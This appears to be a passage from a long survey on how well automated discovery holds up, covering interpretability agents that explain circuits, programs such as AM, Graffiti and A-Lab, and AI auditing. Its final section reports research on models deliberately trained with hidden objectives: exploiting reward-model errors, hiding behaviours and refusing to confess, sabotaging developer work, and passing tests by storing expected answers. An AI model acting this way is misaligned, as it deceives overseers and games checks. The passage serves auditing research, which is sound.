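| Indirect object | "Mary", in the Mary and John sentence | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect object | The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | An end year later than 1732 for a war that began then | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Acronyms | "O", after "Chief Executive Officer" and "CE" | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
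| Coloured objects | The colour of one object from a list | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | The object in a particular box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

For each component, the agent starts with attention patterns and logit-lens readings from 10 of its 20 prompts. In each round that follows, it proposes three to five hypotheses and runs new experiments, averaging 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls. Its instructions require patching. Claude Opus 4.1 then sorts the finished descriptions into groups without running any more experiments.

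For comparison, the team also tried one-shot labelling with the same language model and tools, and picked the alternative prompts for the patching experiments at random.

The team scored both systems with three measures:

- **Component functionality accuracy.** GPT-5 reads the description of one component and matches it to one of the published group descriptions. The score is the share of components that it matches to the right group.
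- **Cluster functionality accuracy.** GPT-5 does the same with the description of each group the system formed. The score is the share of components matched correctly within each group, averaged over the groups.
- **Component assignment accuracy.** This measure ignores the descriptions. It pairs the system's groups with the published ones so that they overlap as much as possible, and counts the components that end up in the right place.

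Suppose the published groups are {A, B, C} and {D, E}, and the agent forms {A, B} and {C, D, E}. If GPT-5 matches {A, B} to {A, B, C} and {C, D, E} to {D, E}, cluster functionality accuracy is the average of 2/2 and 2/3, or 83 percent. Component assignment accuracy is 4 out of 5, or 80 percent.

Both systems came fairly close to the published accounts, and the agent did about as well as one-shot labelling. The agent may have gained little from choosing its own experiments on these circuits, or the measures may be too coarse to show what it gained. GPT-5 has to choose from a handful of descriptions, and on the greater-than task random guessing would be right half the time.

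In a run on head 9.9, a name mover, the agent concluded that the head finds the person who is not acting and promotes that person's name. In the published account, the head only copies a name, and other heads steer it away from the wrong one. GPT-5 would probably still match the agent's description to the name movers, because the other five groups fit worse. That match would hide the disagreement between the two accounts about which part of the model chooses the name. Someone who wanted to change that choice would need to know which part makes it.

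### When the published answer is doubtful

A rediscovery test also relies on the known answer being correct. The published analysis of Pythia-160M calls head 2.6 a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues ran the head on 150 examples of general text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of them.

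That is still far more often than chance would produce in a reasonably long text, so the label describes a real tendency. But the label leaves out what the head does the rest of the time, and an agent could lose points for describing the head more accurately.

The entity-tracking circuit has the same problem on a larger scale. In its published account, 40 heads are described as "value fetchers" that attend to the correct object and copy it. Haklay and colleagues checked each of them on 500 examples. Only 12 of the 40 attended most to the correct object in more than half of the examples, and head 14.13 did so in 2 percent.

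### Signs of recall

To test Claude Opus 4.1's prior knowledge of the indirect-object circuit, the team gave it the circuit's name and one example sentence, with no experiments or web access. The answer they published put 16 of the circuit's 18 heads in the right groups and added two wrong heads to one group. GPT-5, the judge, also had prior knowledge of parts of the circuit.

This knowledge was hard to see in ordinary use. Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and it avoided the published terms in most of its descriptions, although a one-shot description of head 9.9 did use "name mover". Neither system reproduced the published account perfectly, even though the model behind both could list most of it. A reader who looked only for published terms or suspiciously perfect answers would have missed the problem.

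A system can also reproduce a published answer without recalling the specific paper. When the team asked Claude about the entity-tracking circuit, it replied that it had no specific information. It then often described a process much like the published one, in which early heads link objects to boxes and later heads retrieve the right object. The task has a limited number of sensible solutions, so an informed guess can match the literature.

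A search of the logs can catch some cases of recall by finding facts that the agent could not have learned from its materials. *ReproBAIT* (2026), a test in which agents rebuild published biological AI tools, used a language model for this search and flagged 7 of 72 runs as clear recall and 17 as possible recall. Of these 24 runs, 17 involved the same tool, so the risk can vary a lot between tasks in one benchmark. The search cannot catch an agent that recalls the answer and then logs a plausible account of finding it.

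Asking for the answer before giving any evidence is more informative. For head 8.3, a researcher could describe the model and the task, ask five times what the head does, and save the replies. If three replies say the head computes the next day, reaching the same conclusion after the experiments adds little. The researcher should also hide the layer and head numbers during the analysis, since Haklay and colleagues' agent received them and could have used them to recall head 9.9 from memory.

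A more thorough remedy is to test the system on a network whose explanation nobody has published, such as a model with a planted behaviour. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) takes a similar approach, using partly artificial circuits whose workings are known. These are smaller and tidier than most natural circuits, so success on them may not carry over to natural ones.

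### Mixing in shuffled results

Haklay and colleagues also tried to measure how much their systems relied on the experiments. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, they replaced every result with a mixture:

(1 − *α*) × real result + *α* × shuffled result

The shuffled result contains the same numbers in a random order. In an attention pattern, for example, the weights stay the same but move to different words. At *α* = 0 the system receives the real results, and at *α* = 1 it receives only noise. A system that relied entirely on memory should do equally well at both values.

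The team tested values from 0.5 to 1 as well as 0. Both systems' performance changed little up to 0.7 and was much worse above it. This drop shows that the experiments mattered, but it does not rule out recall. The agent had instructions to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it might have followed the noise even if it remembered the circuit.

The flat part is ambiguous because the evidence may survive the mixing. Suppose a head puts 0.80 of its attention on the recipient's name and shares the rest among three other words. Shuffling moves the large weight to a random word, a different one in each prompt, so over many prompts the shuffled part averages out to 0.25 per word. The averages are then:

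| *α* | Weight on the recipient | Weight on each other word, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At 0.7 the recipient still gets about twice as much attention as any other word, and an agent could notice this by comparing several prompts, without recalling the circuit. An agent that did recall the circuit would also do well at 0.7, so we cannot tell from the score alone whether an agent found the answer or remembered it.

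One way to test whether an agent found the answer or already knew it is to give it clean results from the wrong head. The researcher would tell the agent it is studying head 9.9 but send it results from a head that attends to the previous token. An agent that follows the evidence should describe a previous-token head, while one that relies on memory should describe a name mover. Unlike noise, these results would give the agent a clear alternative to find.

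### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues' other remedy needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change what the model predicts. An attention head has two sets of weights that can be swapped separately. The KQ weights (key and query) determine where the head attends, and the OV weights (output and value) determine what it writes. The team swapped each set in turn and defined the distance between heads *h*₁ and *h*₂ as:

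dist(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ × (√JSD<sub>KQ</sub> + √JSD<sub>OV</sub>)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, here the model's predictions before and after the swap. Suppose "Mary" and "John" are the only possible answers, and "Mary" starts with a probability of 0.70. With logarithms to base 2, a swap that lowers "Mary" to 0.68 gives a √JSD of about 0.02, and one that lowers it to 0.20 gives about 0.44.

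The team measured these distances on 40 examples per task and used them to score groupings. For each head, let *a* be its average distance to the other heads in its group and *b* its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

This is close to 1 if the head is much nearer to its own group, and negative if it is nearer to another group. The score of a grouping is the average over its heads:

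| Task | Random | Expert | Agent, average | Agent, best run | One-shot, average | One-shot, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
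| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

(The greater-than circuit is missing. All its heads belong to one published group, so there is nothing to separate.)

The experts' groupings beat random ones on every task, which is some evidence that the measure detects real structure. On average both systems also beat random groupings, but their scores were close to zero and usually below the experts'. The best runs look better partly because each is the best of fifteen. On coloured objects even the experts' grouping scored only 0.02, so the swaps give little support to the published groups there. On four of the five tasks, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree better with the published ones, but on Pythia-160M there was almost no relationship.

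Two heads can also be close without doing the same job. Swapping them will change little if neither has much effect on the output, or if backup heads compensate, as they do when researchers switch off the name movers. A researcher can check for this by first switching off each head and setting aside those whose removal barely changes the output.

The silhouette score also doesn't measure whether the descriptions are correct. An agent could group the name movers correctly, call them "heads that detect verbs", and still get the same score. The score doesn't show whether the agent relied on recall either, since an agent that remembered the published groups would score 0.21 on the first task without running any experiments. It is most useful for circuits that nobody has explained yet, where the agent has no published grouping to remember and the researcher has none to compare with.

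## How often machine discoveries held up

An agent that works out its answer from experiments instead of recalling it can still be wrong. Other people have had years or decades to prove, refute or look up what discovery programs reported.

In this section, a claim is confirmed if it was formally proved, held up on new data, or passed an independent check. It is already known if someone had published it earlier, and trivial if it is true but follows easily from common knowledge. The remaining claims either failed or are unchecked. Unchecked claims include those whose tests are too few or too mixed to settle them.

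These cases can't be used to calculate a success rate for machine discovery in general, because programs became famous by finding something and critics mostly re-examined the famous ones.

### AM by its author's count

AM, the 1970s program that reached arithmetic by editing short Lisp definitions, produced about 200 new concepts. In *Evaluating AM* (1978), Lenat called about 130 of them acceptable, meaning that a mathematician might have considered them. About two dozen of these were significant, including some that mathematicians already knew well. He called the remaining 60 or 70 of the 200 "real losers".

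One loser, Insert-o-Equal, checks whether two things are equal and then inserts the answer into a third. Given the sets {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, it returns {False, 5, 6}. AM worked on each loser for an average of 1.5 tasks, about half as many as for the acceptable concepts, and ended up rating nearly all the losers lower.

AM's success rate therefore depends on the standard. About 65 percent of its concepts were acceptable and 12 percent were significant, but only two of its ideas were new to Lenat. He asked whether an idea was new to him as well as to mathematics because, if he already knew a result, he might have unknowingly written rules that led to it.

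The first of the two ideas concerned numbers with more divisors than any smaller number. For example, 12 has six divisors (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12), while no smaller number has more than four. AM found a regularity in their prime factors. One such regularity is that a smaller prime appears at least as many times as a larger one, as in 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5. Lenat developed a small theory of these numbers by hand, then learned that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had published the same definition and the same regularity in 1915. Lenat's methods and some of his results differed from Ramanujan's, but AM's own contribution was already known.

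The second idea applied Goldbach's conjecture to geometry. Any angle between 0° and 180° is within 1° of the sum of two angles from a set containing 0°, 1° and every prime number of degrees up to 179°. This is true but trivial, because every angle is within 1° of an even number of degrees, and anyone can check by hand that each even number up to 180 is the sum of two numbers in the set.

It is easy to find a smaller set that does the same, although Lenat said it was hard. His set has 43 angles, and these 19 are enough: 0°, 2°, 4° and so on up to 18°, plus 20°, 40°, 60° and so on up to 180°. For instance, 120° plus 16° approximates 137°.

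Lenat wrote that AM produced a couple of great concepts but could not develop them well, so a person had to finish the best examples. In a passage that a formatting command kept out of the printed text, he counted two moments of insight and about twenty times as many moments of "stupid misdirection".

### Whether AM worked as described

AM's results were also evidence that rules of thumb can drive discovery, but only if the program worked the way Lenat's thesis described. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM: a case study in AI methodology*, objected that AM's techniques were "somewhat obscure" despite its impressive performance. In the 1990 reprint, they complained more generally that a written theory may not match the program in detail, and that writers sometimes conceal the difference.

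Lenat drafted a reply in 1982, before his critics' article appeared in print. He accepted much of their criticism and agreed with the lesson they drew from it. The thesis listed more than 240 rules, but the code had only about 150 because he had often combined several into one large block. The thesis attached the rules for suggesting new tasks to individual concepts, but the code kept them in a single list, which AM ran in full when the top task on its agenda fell below a certain priority. Lenat maintained that he had described the program's control structure correctly, and argued that the thesis could not have been too sloppy if his critics had been able to guess the right answers.

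Lenat replied that the obscure parts were at the heart of how AM worked, because much of its power came from writing tiny Lisp programs and testing them. He and Brown developed this into their 1983 explanation, which attributes some of AM's success to the Lisp notation, where a reader of the thesis would have credited the rules.

The reply confirms that the printed rules differed from the code, but it doesn't show how much this affected the results. To find out, other people would have had to run AM with parts changed. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because researchers had not done such follow-up studies. Haase did later rebuild parts of AM, though.

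For decades, nobody outside Lenat's circle could easily have done so, because he said he had kept no copies of AM or EURISKO. In November 2023, a programmer searched the web for file names printed in Lenat's thesis and found both programs in an archive of old Stanford files. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* explains that a password had protected Lenat's files until his death. Another programmer has since run EURISKO with almost no changes, and the published code includes instructions for doing the same.

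Researchers can now count AM's rules, remove some, and test whether it still discovers the concept of number. They would first have to work out which versions of the archived files belong together, since one of the main files is much newer than the others. Even if the program runs, it may not make the same discoveries without Lenat at the keyboard.

### Fish oil and magnesium

Swanson's hypotheses about fish oil and magnesium are the standard success stories of literature-based discovery, but a person made them, not a machine. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* (Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu, 2019) describes how he examined the titles of medical papers by hand. Patients with Raynaud's syndrome tend to have thick blood and platelets that clump together. Fish oil reduces both, so Swanson proposed it as a treatment.

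*Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* tested whether an automatic ranking of such links would have picked out Swanson's choices. Its network contained 112,805 terms from 12.9 million medical records. When terms were ranked by the number of links they shared with each disease, fish oil came 1,025th for Raynaud's syndrome and magnesium came 166th for migraine. A second method, which gave more weight to informative links, ranked them 1,512th and 458th.

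Those are high positions among so many terms, but a researcher would still have had to read past a thousand others to reach fish oil. Swanson did not search this way, so the ranking doesn't test his method, but it does show how much he relied on his medical judgement to select terms.

The first trial of fish oil gave encouraging results. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) compared fish oil with olive oil in 32 patients, and neither the patients nor the researchers knew who was taking which. After six weeks, the median time that patients in the fish-oil group spent in the cold before blood stopped flowing in one finger had risen from 31 to 47 minutes.

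The benefit appeared only in patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease. By the six- or twelve-week visit, cold no longer caused an attack in 5 of 11 such patients on fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. The trial reports a P-value of 0.05 for this difference, but Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small groups, gives about 0.16 on the same counts, so this part of the evidence is weak.

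Little research followed, and a literature search in the ranking study found only five papers on fish oil and Raynaud's. Three were about text mining, one was the 1989 trial, and the fifth found no significant effect in patients with a related blood disorder. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009) pooled trials of several treatments for Raynaud's, including three trials of essential fatty acids, and found no significant differences for nutritional supplements. Most of the trials it covered were of poor quality, so they do not refute the hypothesis either. Thilakaratne and colleagues write that experiments have "proven" Swanson's observations, but after nearly four decades it is still unsettled whether fish oil works as a treatment.

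The idea that magnesium helps with migraine has better support, but others had reported it before Swanson published eleven indirect links between the two in 1988. *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* (Swanson, 2011) describes a 1967 book with six sentences on stopping migraine attacks with magnesium injections, and a 1973 article that reported success in ten patients. Only two papers had cited the article by 1988.

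Swanson had discussed both reports in his 1988 paper. Over the next ten years, other papers cited the 1973 article 14 times and two neglected papers from 1985 another 43 times. All but two of these 57 citations came from papers that also cited Swanson. His analysis probably revived a neglected idea, which may have been more useful than proposing a new one.

The trial results mostly favour magnesium but differ on what it does. *Magnesium and Migraine* describes a 2015 review that found limited evidence from four trials, and a 2016 analysis in which oral magnesium reduced the frequency and intensity of attacks. *Nutritional supplements for migraine prevention* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 trials of several supplements. Magnesium lowered the severity of attacks by 3.6 points on a ten-point scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.5 to 6.5. It reduced the number of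 attacks by 0.8 a month, but the confidence interval included zero. Magnesium is best coded as "already known", with partial confirmation since.

### Graffiti's conjectures

Mathematics offers a more decisive check, since a single counterexample refutes a general claim. Graffiti, a program that the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote in the mid-1980s, proposes conjectures about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. It looks for relationships between numerical properties of graphs that hold for every graph in its database. DIMACS, a research centre for discrete mathematics, counted over 900 conjectures and described a public list of which were open, refuted or proved. New counterexamples went into the database so that Graffiti would not propose the same false conjectures again.

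Graffiti's conjecture 29 is a small example of how a refutation works. It held that a graph's Randić index is never larger than the number of negative eigenvalues of the graph's adjacency matrix (a table with a 1 for each joined pair of points and a 0 for every other pair). The Randić index is the sum of 1/√(ab) over all the lines in the graph, where a and b are the numbers of lines that meet at each line's two ends.

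Roucairol (2024), in *Refutation of Spectral Graph Theory Conjectures with Search Algorithms*, gives a counterexample with seven points. Picture a hexagon with a seventh point in the middle, joined to every second corner. Six of its nine lines run between a point with three lines and a point with two, and the other three run between points with three lines each. The index is

6 × 1/√6 + 3 × 1/3 ≈ 3.45

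The eigenvalues are √7, 1, 1, 0, −1, −1 and −√7. Three are negative, and 3.45 is larger than 3, so the conjecture is false.

In the early 1990s, Brewster, Dinneen and Faber's *A computational attack on the conjectures of Graffiti* tested about 200 of Graffiti's conjectures on every graph with up to ten points, roughly 12 million graphs. More than 40 failed. Conjecture 137 survived the test, but mathematicians later disproved it with an argument about a special class of graphs. Its smallest known counterexample has 101 points.

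A refutation can be wrong too. Roucairol reports that an earlier computer search claimed to refute conjecture 137 but used the wrong definition of one of its quantities, so it had correctly refuted a different statement.

Even false conjectures can lead to useful work. DeLaVina says in *Some History of the Development of Graffiti* that Graffiti's conjectures inspired about eighty papers, some by leading mathematicians such as Paul Erdős. Valdes-Perez mentions one conjecture whose proof appeared in the *Journal of Graph Theory*. This record is also affected by selection, because mathematicians chose to work on the conjectures they found interesting.

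Mathematicians are still settling conjectures from a successor program, Graffiti.pc. Ferudun's *Three Graffiti.pc Conjectures on Largest Induced Trees* (2026) proved three of them. *Lean-Certified Infinite Counterexamples to Written on the Wall II Conjecture 194* (2026) refuted another with an infinite family of counterexamples. Its author used OpenAI's Codex to help with the calculations and with the formal proof in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language.

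Other conjectures have been neither proved nor disproved. *In Reverie Together* (Davila, Brimkov and Pepper, 2025) presents four from a related program, TxGraffiti, that hold on hundreds of graphs. As conjecture 137 showed, that is too few to rule out a rare exception.

### Materials from GNoME and A-Lab

The usual way to check a predicted material is to make it and identify the product. Google DeepMind's GNoME predicted 2.2 million crystal structures in 2023. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, by Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, reports that about 381,000 of them were among the most stable, meaning that, according to calculations, they would not tend to break down into other known materials. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures.

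These 736 matches are good evidence that the method can recognise stable structures, but they cannot show that the materials were new discoveries, since other people had made them. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two materials chemists, examined samples of the list and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, and thousands contained rare radioactive elements. Google DeepMind stood by its claims and pointed to the hundreds of structures that laboratories had made. The dispute was partly about what counts as a discovery. Most of the 381,000 predictions have not been checked.

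A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, made materials itself. It mixed and heated powders, took X-ray patterns of the products, and used software to identify them. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in 2023 that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined A-Lab's X-ray patterns and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They thought about two-thirds of its claimed successes were probably known compounds with a different arrangement of atoms.

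Suppose a predicted compound has atoms of two metals, M and N, in separate positions in a repeating order. In the real powder, M and N might be scattered at random over the same positions, as in a compound that chemists already know. The two structures share most of their X-ray peaks, but the ordered one has extra peaks that are often weak. Software that relies mainly on the strong peaks can therefore report the new compound when the laboratory has made the known one.

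The predictions included only ordered structures, so the scattered version was outside A-Lab's hypothesis language, and more experiments of the same kind would have produced more wrong identifications. Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the project, replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and agreed that a person could analyse the patterns more carefully. The robots did make many of the intended compositions, so his reply supports A-Lab as a demonstration, but it does not support the claim of 41 new compounds.

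### Biomedical claims by language models

Language-model systems have made medical and biological claims that laboratories can test quickly, at least in cells. It is often harder to settle whether the claims are new. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025), by Gottweis, Weng and colleagues at Google, describes a group of agents that propose and rank hypotheses. One test of the system came from José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London, who had worked out how certain pieces of DNA spread between many species of bacteria but had not published the answer. Their answer was that the pieces build their own shells but take tails from different viruses.

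Within two days, the system's top hypothesis matched the one the Imperial team had reached after years of work. The team's experiments support this hypothesis, which was unpublished, so the system could not simply have looked it up. But *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that the system had received an earlier paper by the same team, which described these pieces of DNA taking tails from viruses. The team had believed that this happened only inside a single cell. The system dropped that assumption, which is a real contribution but a much smaller one than solving the puzzle from scratch.

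The same system proposed existing drugs for liver fibrosis, and some of them worked in tests on liver cells. A specialist told *New Scientist* that researchers already knew the drugs acted against fibrosis. An answer like this can be correct and useful without being a discovery.

In May 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse presented Robin, an AI system that proposed the glaucoma drug ripasudil for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. Robin suggested the experiments and analysed the data, while people did the laboratory work. The drug helped cultured retinal cells take up debris, a process that may fail in the disease. Scientists had already suggested drugs of the same class for other forms of macular degeneration, so the new part of the claim was narrow. Experiments on cultured cells also cannot show whether the drug preserves sight. Swanson's fish oil proposal did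 reach a trial in patients, but it is still unsettled.

### Mathematics in 2026

Language models have a much clearer record in mathematics. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) reports more than 15 counterexamples that its author found with GPT Pro over 12 months, and includes code for checking them. It also lists an OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A group of mathematicians verified and published a version of the argument.

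A list of successes leaves out the failed attempts, but a release by OpenAI on 6 October 2026 gives some idea of how many there are. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, or about 9 percent.

A sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). That is 0.4 percent, but it counts only the errors that came to light within a day. A more useful figure is the share of papers that came with proof code a computer can check, which was about 45 percent, or some 325 papers (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, November 2026). Readers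 can be confident that those proofs contain no sign errors, because Lean would reject the faulty step.

People still need to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. A proof checker would have accepted the mistaken refutation of Graffiti's conjecture 137, because the argument was correct but about the wrong quantity. Reading one definition takes much less time than reading a long proof, so formal code still greatly reduces the work. For the other 55 percent, people have to read the arguments or translate them into a formal language.

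A proof does not establish that a result is new, either. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten open problems from a list of Erdős's questions. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the list, explained that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found correct answers in published papers, which improved Bloom's list.

### What settles a claim

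The main cases, including two from earlier sections, look like this when they are sorted by the kind of check:

| Claim | Main check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AM's numbers with many divisors (1976) | Published literature | Already known |
| AM's prime angles (1976) | Proof | True but trivial |
| About 200 Graffiti conjectures (tested in the early 1990s) | Search for counterexamples | More than 40 failed |
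| GPT Pro's counterexamples (2025–26) | Calculation | Confirmed |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts (2026) | Proof, with checkable code for about 45% | Three withdrawn; those that passed Lean confirmed |
| Swanson's fish oil (1986) | Small clinical trials | Unchecked, because the trials do not settle it |
| Swanson's magnesium (1988) | Clinical trials | Already known, later partly confirmed |
| Adam's 12 new gene functions (2009) | Growth experiments | Two supported by its builders' direct tests, ten unchecked |
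| A-Lab's 41 new compounds (2023) | X-ray patterns | Failed on re-analysis, though its builders defend the demonstration |
| GNoME's 381,000 stable materials (2023) | Calculation, with 736 structures made | Mostly unchecked |
| AI co-scientist's virus tails (2025) | Laboratory experiments | Confirmed, but partly known |
| Robin's ripasudil (2025) | Tests on cells | Unchecked in patients |
| Meta-DENDRAL's new rules (1976) | Journal reviewers | Accepted by experts |

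(Eureqa's pendulum laws are missing because physicists already knew them.)

A-Lab's main claim held up less well than Adam's, even though A-Lab is 14 years newer and had better software. The quality of the checks explains this difference better than the age of the systems does. Adam's builders tested some of its findings directly on purified proteins, while A-Lab's X-ray analysis could not reliably distinguish a new compound from a known one.

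The power of the system is harder to rule out as an explanation. Language models produced both the mathematical results of 2026 and the medical hypotheses of 2025, and the mathematics is much more settled. But the models that produced the mathematics were newer and probably stronger. A fair comparison would give one model problems in both fields and follow the answers for several years. Mathematicians would probably settle most of their claims first, because a drug trial takes years no matter which model suggested the drug.

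A more powerful system can also supply its own evidence, if the field has a reliable way of checking it. Graffiti could only propose conjectures, and people had to find the proofs. The OpenAI model wrote proofs, and many of the papers came with code that a computer could check. In medicine, a better argument for ripasudil would still not show what the drug does in patients.

The kind of check therefore better explains how firmly and how soon people can settle a claim than how often claims are true. Graffiti's conjectures had one of the strictest checks, yet at least a fifth of those tested were false. Fish oil has had a weak check and may still turn out to work. A more precise comparison would be misleading because the 13 cases were selected, and some cover a single idea while others cover hundreds of thousands.

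Expert opinion was most useful when it came with a specific test that others could repeat. Leeman and colleagues persuaded many readers because they went through A-Lab's X-ray patterns. Lenat's judgement that 130 of AM's concepts were acceptable is much harder to use, because another mathematician could accept a different number without either being wrong.

Proving or testing a result does not show that it is new. Earlier publications had anticipated results from very different systems in four different decades: AM's best idea, Swanson's magnesium hypothesis, six of Adam's 20 hypotheses, and GPT-5's answers to Erdős's questions. The only way to check is to search the literature, including for the same result under other names. Swanson did this for magnesium in 1988 and discussed the early reports he found in the same paper as his hypothesis, so readers knew from the start which part was new.

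## How often agents' explanations of networks held up

Mathematicians and laboratories have had years to check what discovery programs reported, but interpretability agents date only from about 2023, and few people have gone back to check their explanations. Most of the evidence comes from tests that can expose a wrong explanation, in which researchers plant an answer for the agent to find, compare predictions with new experiments, or repeat the agent's research.

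Many of these tests concern what a whole model does, such as flattering its users, rather than what a single head or neuron does. Anyone can check a claim about behaviour by running the model. An agent that gets such claims right may still be poor at explaining individual components.

### Functions with a known description

In 2023, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues presented FIND, an early test with known answers. The team wrote functions on numbers and on text, and let an agent choose inputs and read the outputs. Many functions had a complication, such as random noise or different behavior over a range of inputs.

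Suppose a function returns 3*x* + 2, except between 10 and 15, where it returns 0. An agent that tries −100, 0, 1 and 100 will report 3*x* + 2 and miss the exception. The agents in FIND tended to make this kind of mistake and failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately. Newer models would probably do better but still find an exception only if they happened to test an input in the right range.

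### Models with a hidden behaviour

An auditing game applies the same idea to a full language model. One team trains the model to have a hidden behaviour, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), the model's hidden aim was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Three of the four teams of researchers who investigated the model found this aim.

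Later in 2025, the company entered an agent in the same game. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden aim in 13 percent of attempts. It often got stuck on an early idea, so the team ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42 percent.

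Running more agents raises the chance that at least one of them is right, but researchers still need a way to recognise the right answer. If ten agents worked independently and each succeeded 13 percent of the time, at least one would have the answer in 75 percent of games. A researcher who runs agents in parallel should therefore report both how often any agent had the answer and how often the combined report did. The 13 and 42 percent figures may also be too high for new games, because the team had used this one while developing the agent.

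Another agent wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had named, and in 88 percent of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. A separate agent held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from invented documents that described it. They then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, half with a milder method and half with a stronger one.

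The auditing agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model. In most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. With 16 runs for each model and tool, these were some of the results:

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model that writes many prompts | 58.0% |
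| Having the model write the user's next message, with the helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with the helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

This measure is generous because it allows ten guesses. Even in a successful run, a developer might have to test all ten to find the right one.

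Success also depended heavily on how the team had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3 percent for models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, and 22.2 percent for models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Interpretability tools raised the average for the first group from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training, agents with these tools did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than agents that could only chat.

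The agents often failed to use good evidence. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the text-continuation tool without a helper, the agent never called it. In another case, a model wrote programs that passed tests by storing the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder showed active features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

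Tools could also mislead the agent. Models steered towards honesty often falsely reported having faults, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, so a stronger one might use the same tools better.

A human auditor can recover some of the lost evidence. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. Using the agent's reports and transcripts, a researcher classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs.

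The agent had the evidence but lost it when it combined the transcripts. Suppose 20 of 2,000 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest average 3. The overall average is then 3.07, which is hard to tell from a harmless model's 3. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide what they were doing, which made the test easier. But even the harmless versions misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which helped to mask the sabotage.

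### How planted behaviours differ from natural ones

Training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave traces that are easy to read. Suppose researchers train a model to keep the word "lighthouse" secret. An auditor can list the concepts that are active when the model begins its answer and look for any that appear nowhere in the conversation. If "lighthouse" is one of these, it is probably the secret.

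This method is much less useful for natural behaviours, because their cause is often something in the prompt. If one misleading word causes a model to make a mistake, that word's concept will be active, but so will the concepts of all the other words. The auditor has to work out which concept caused the mistake.

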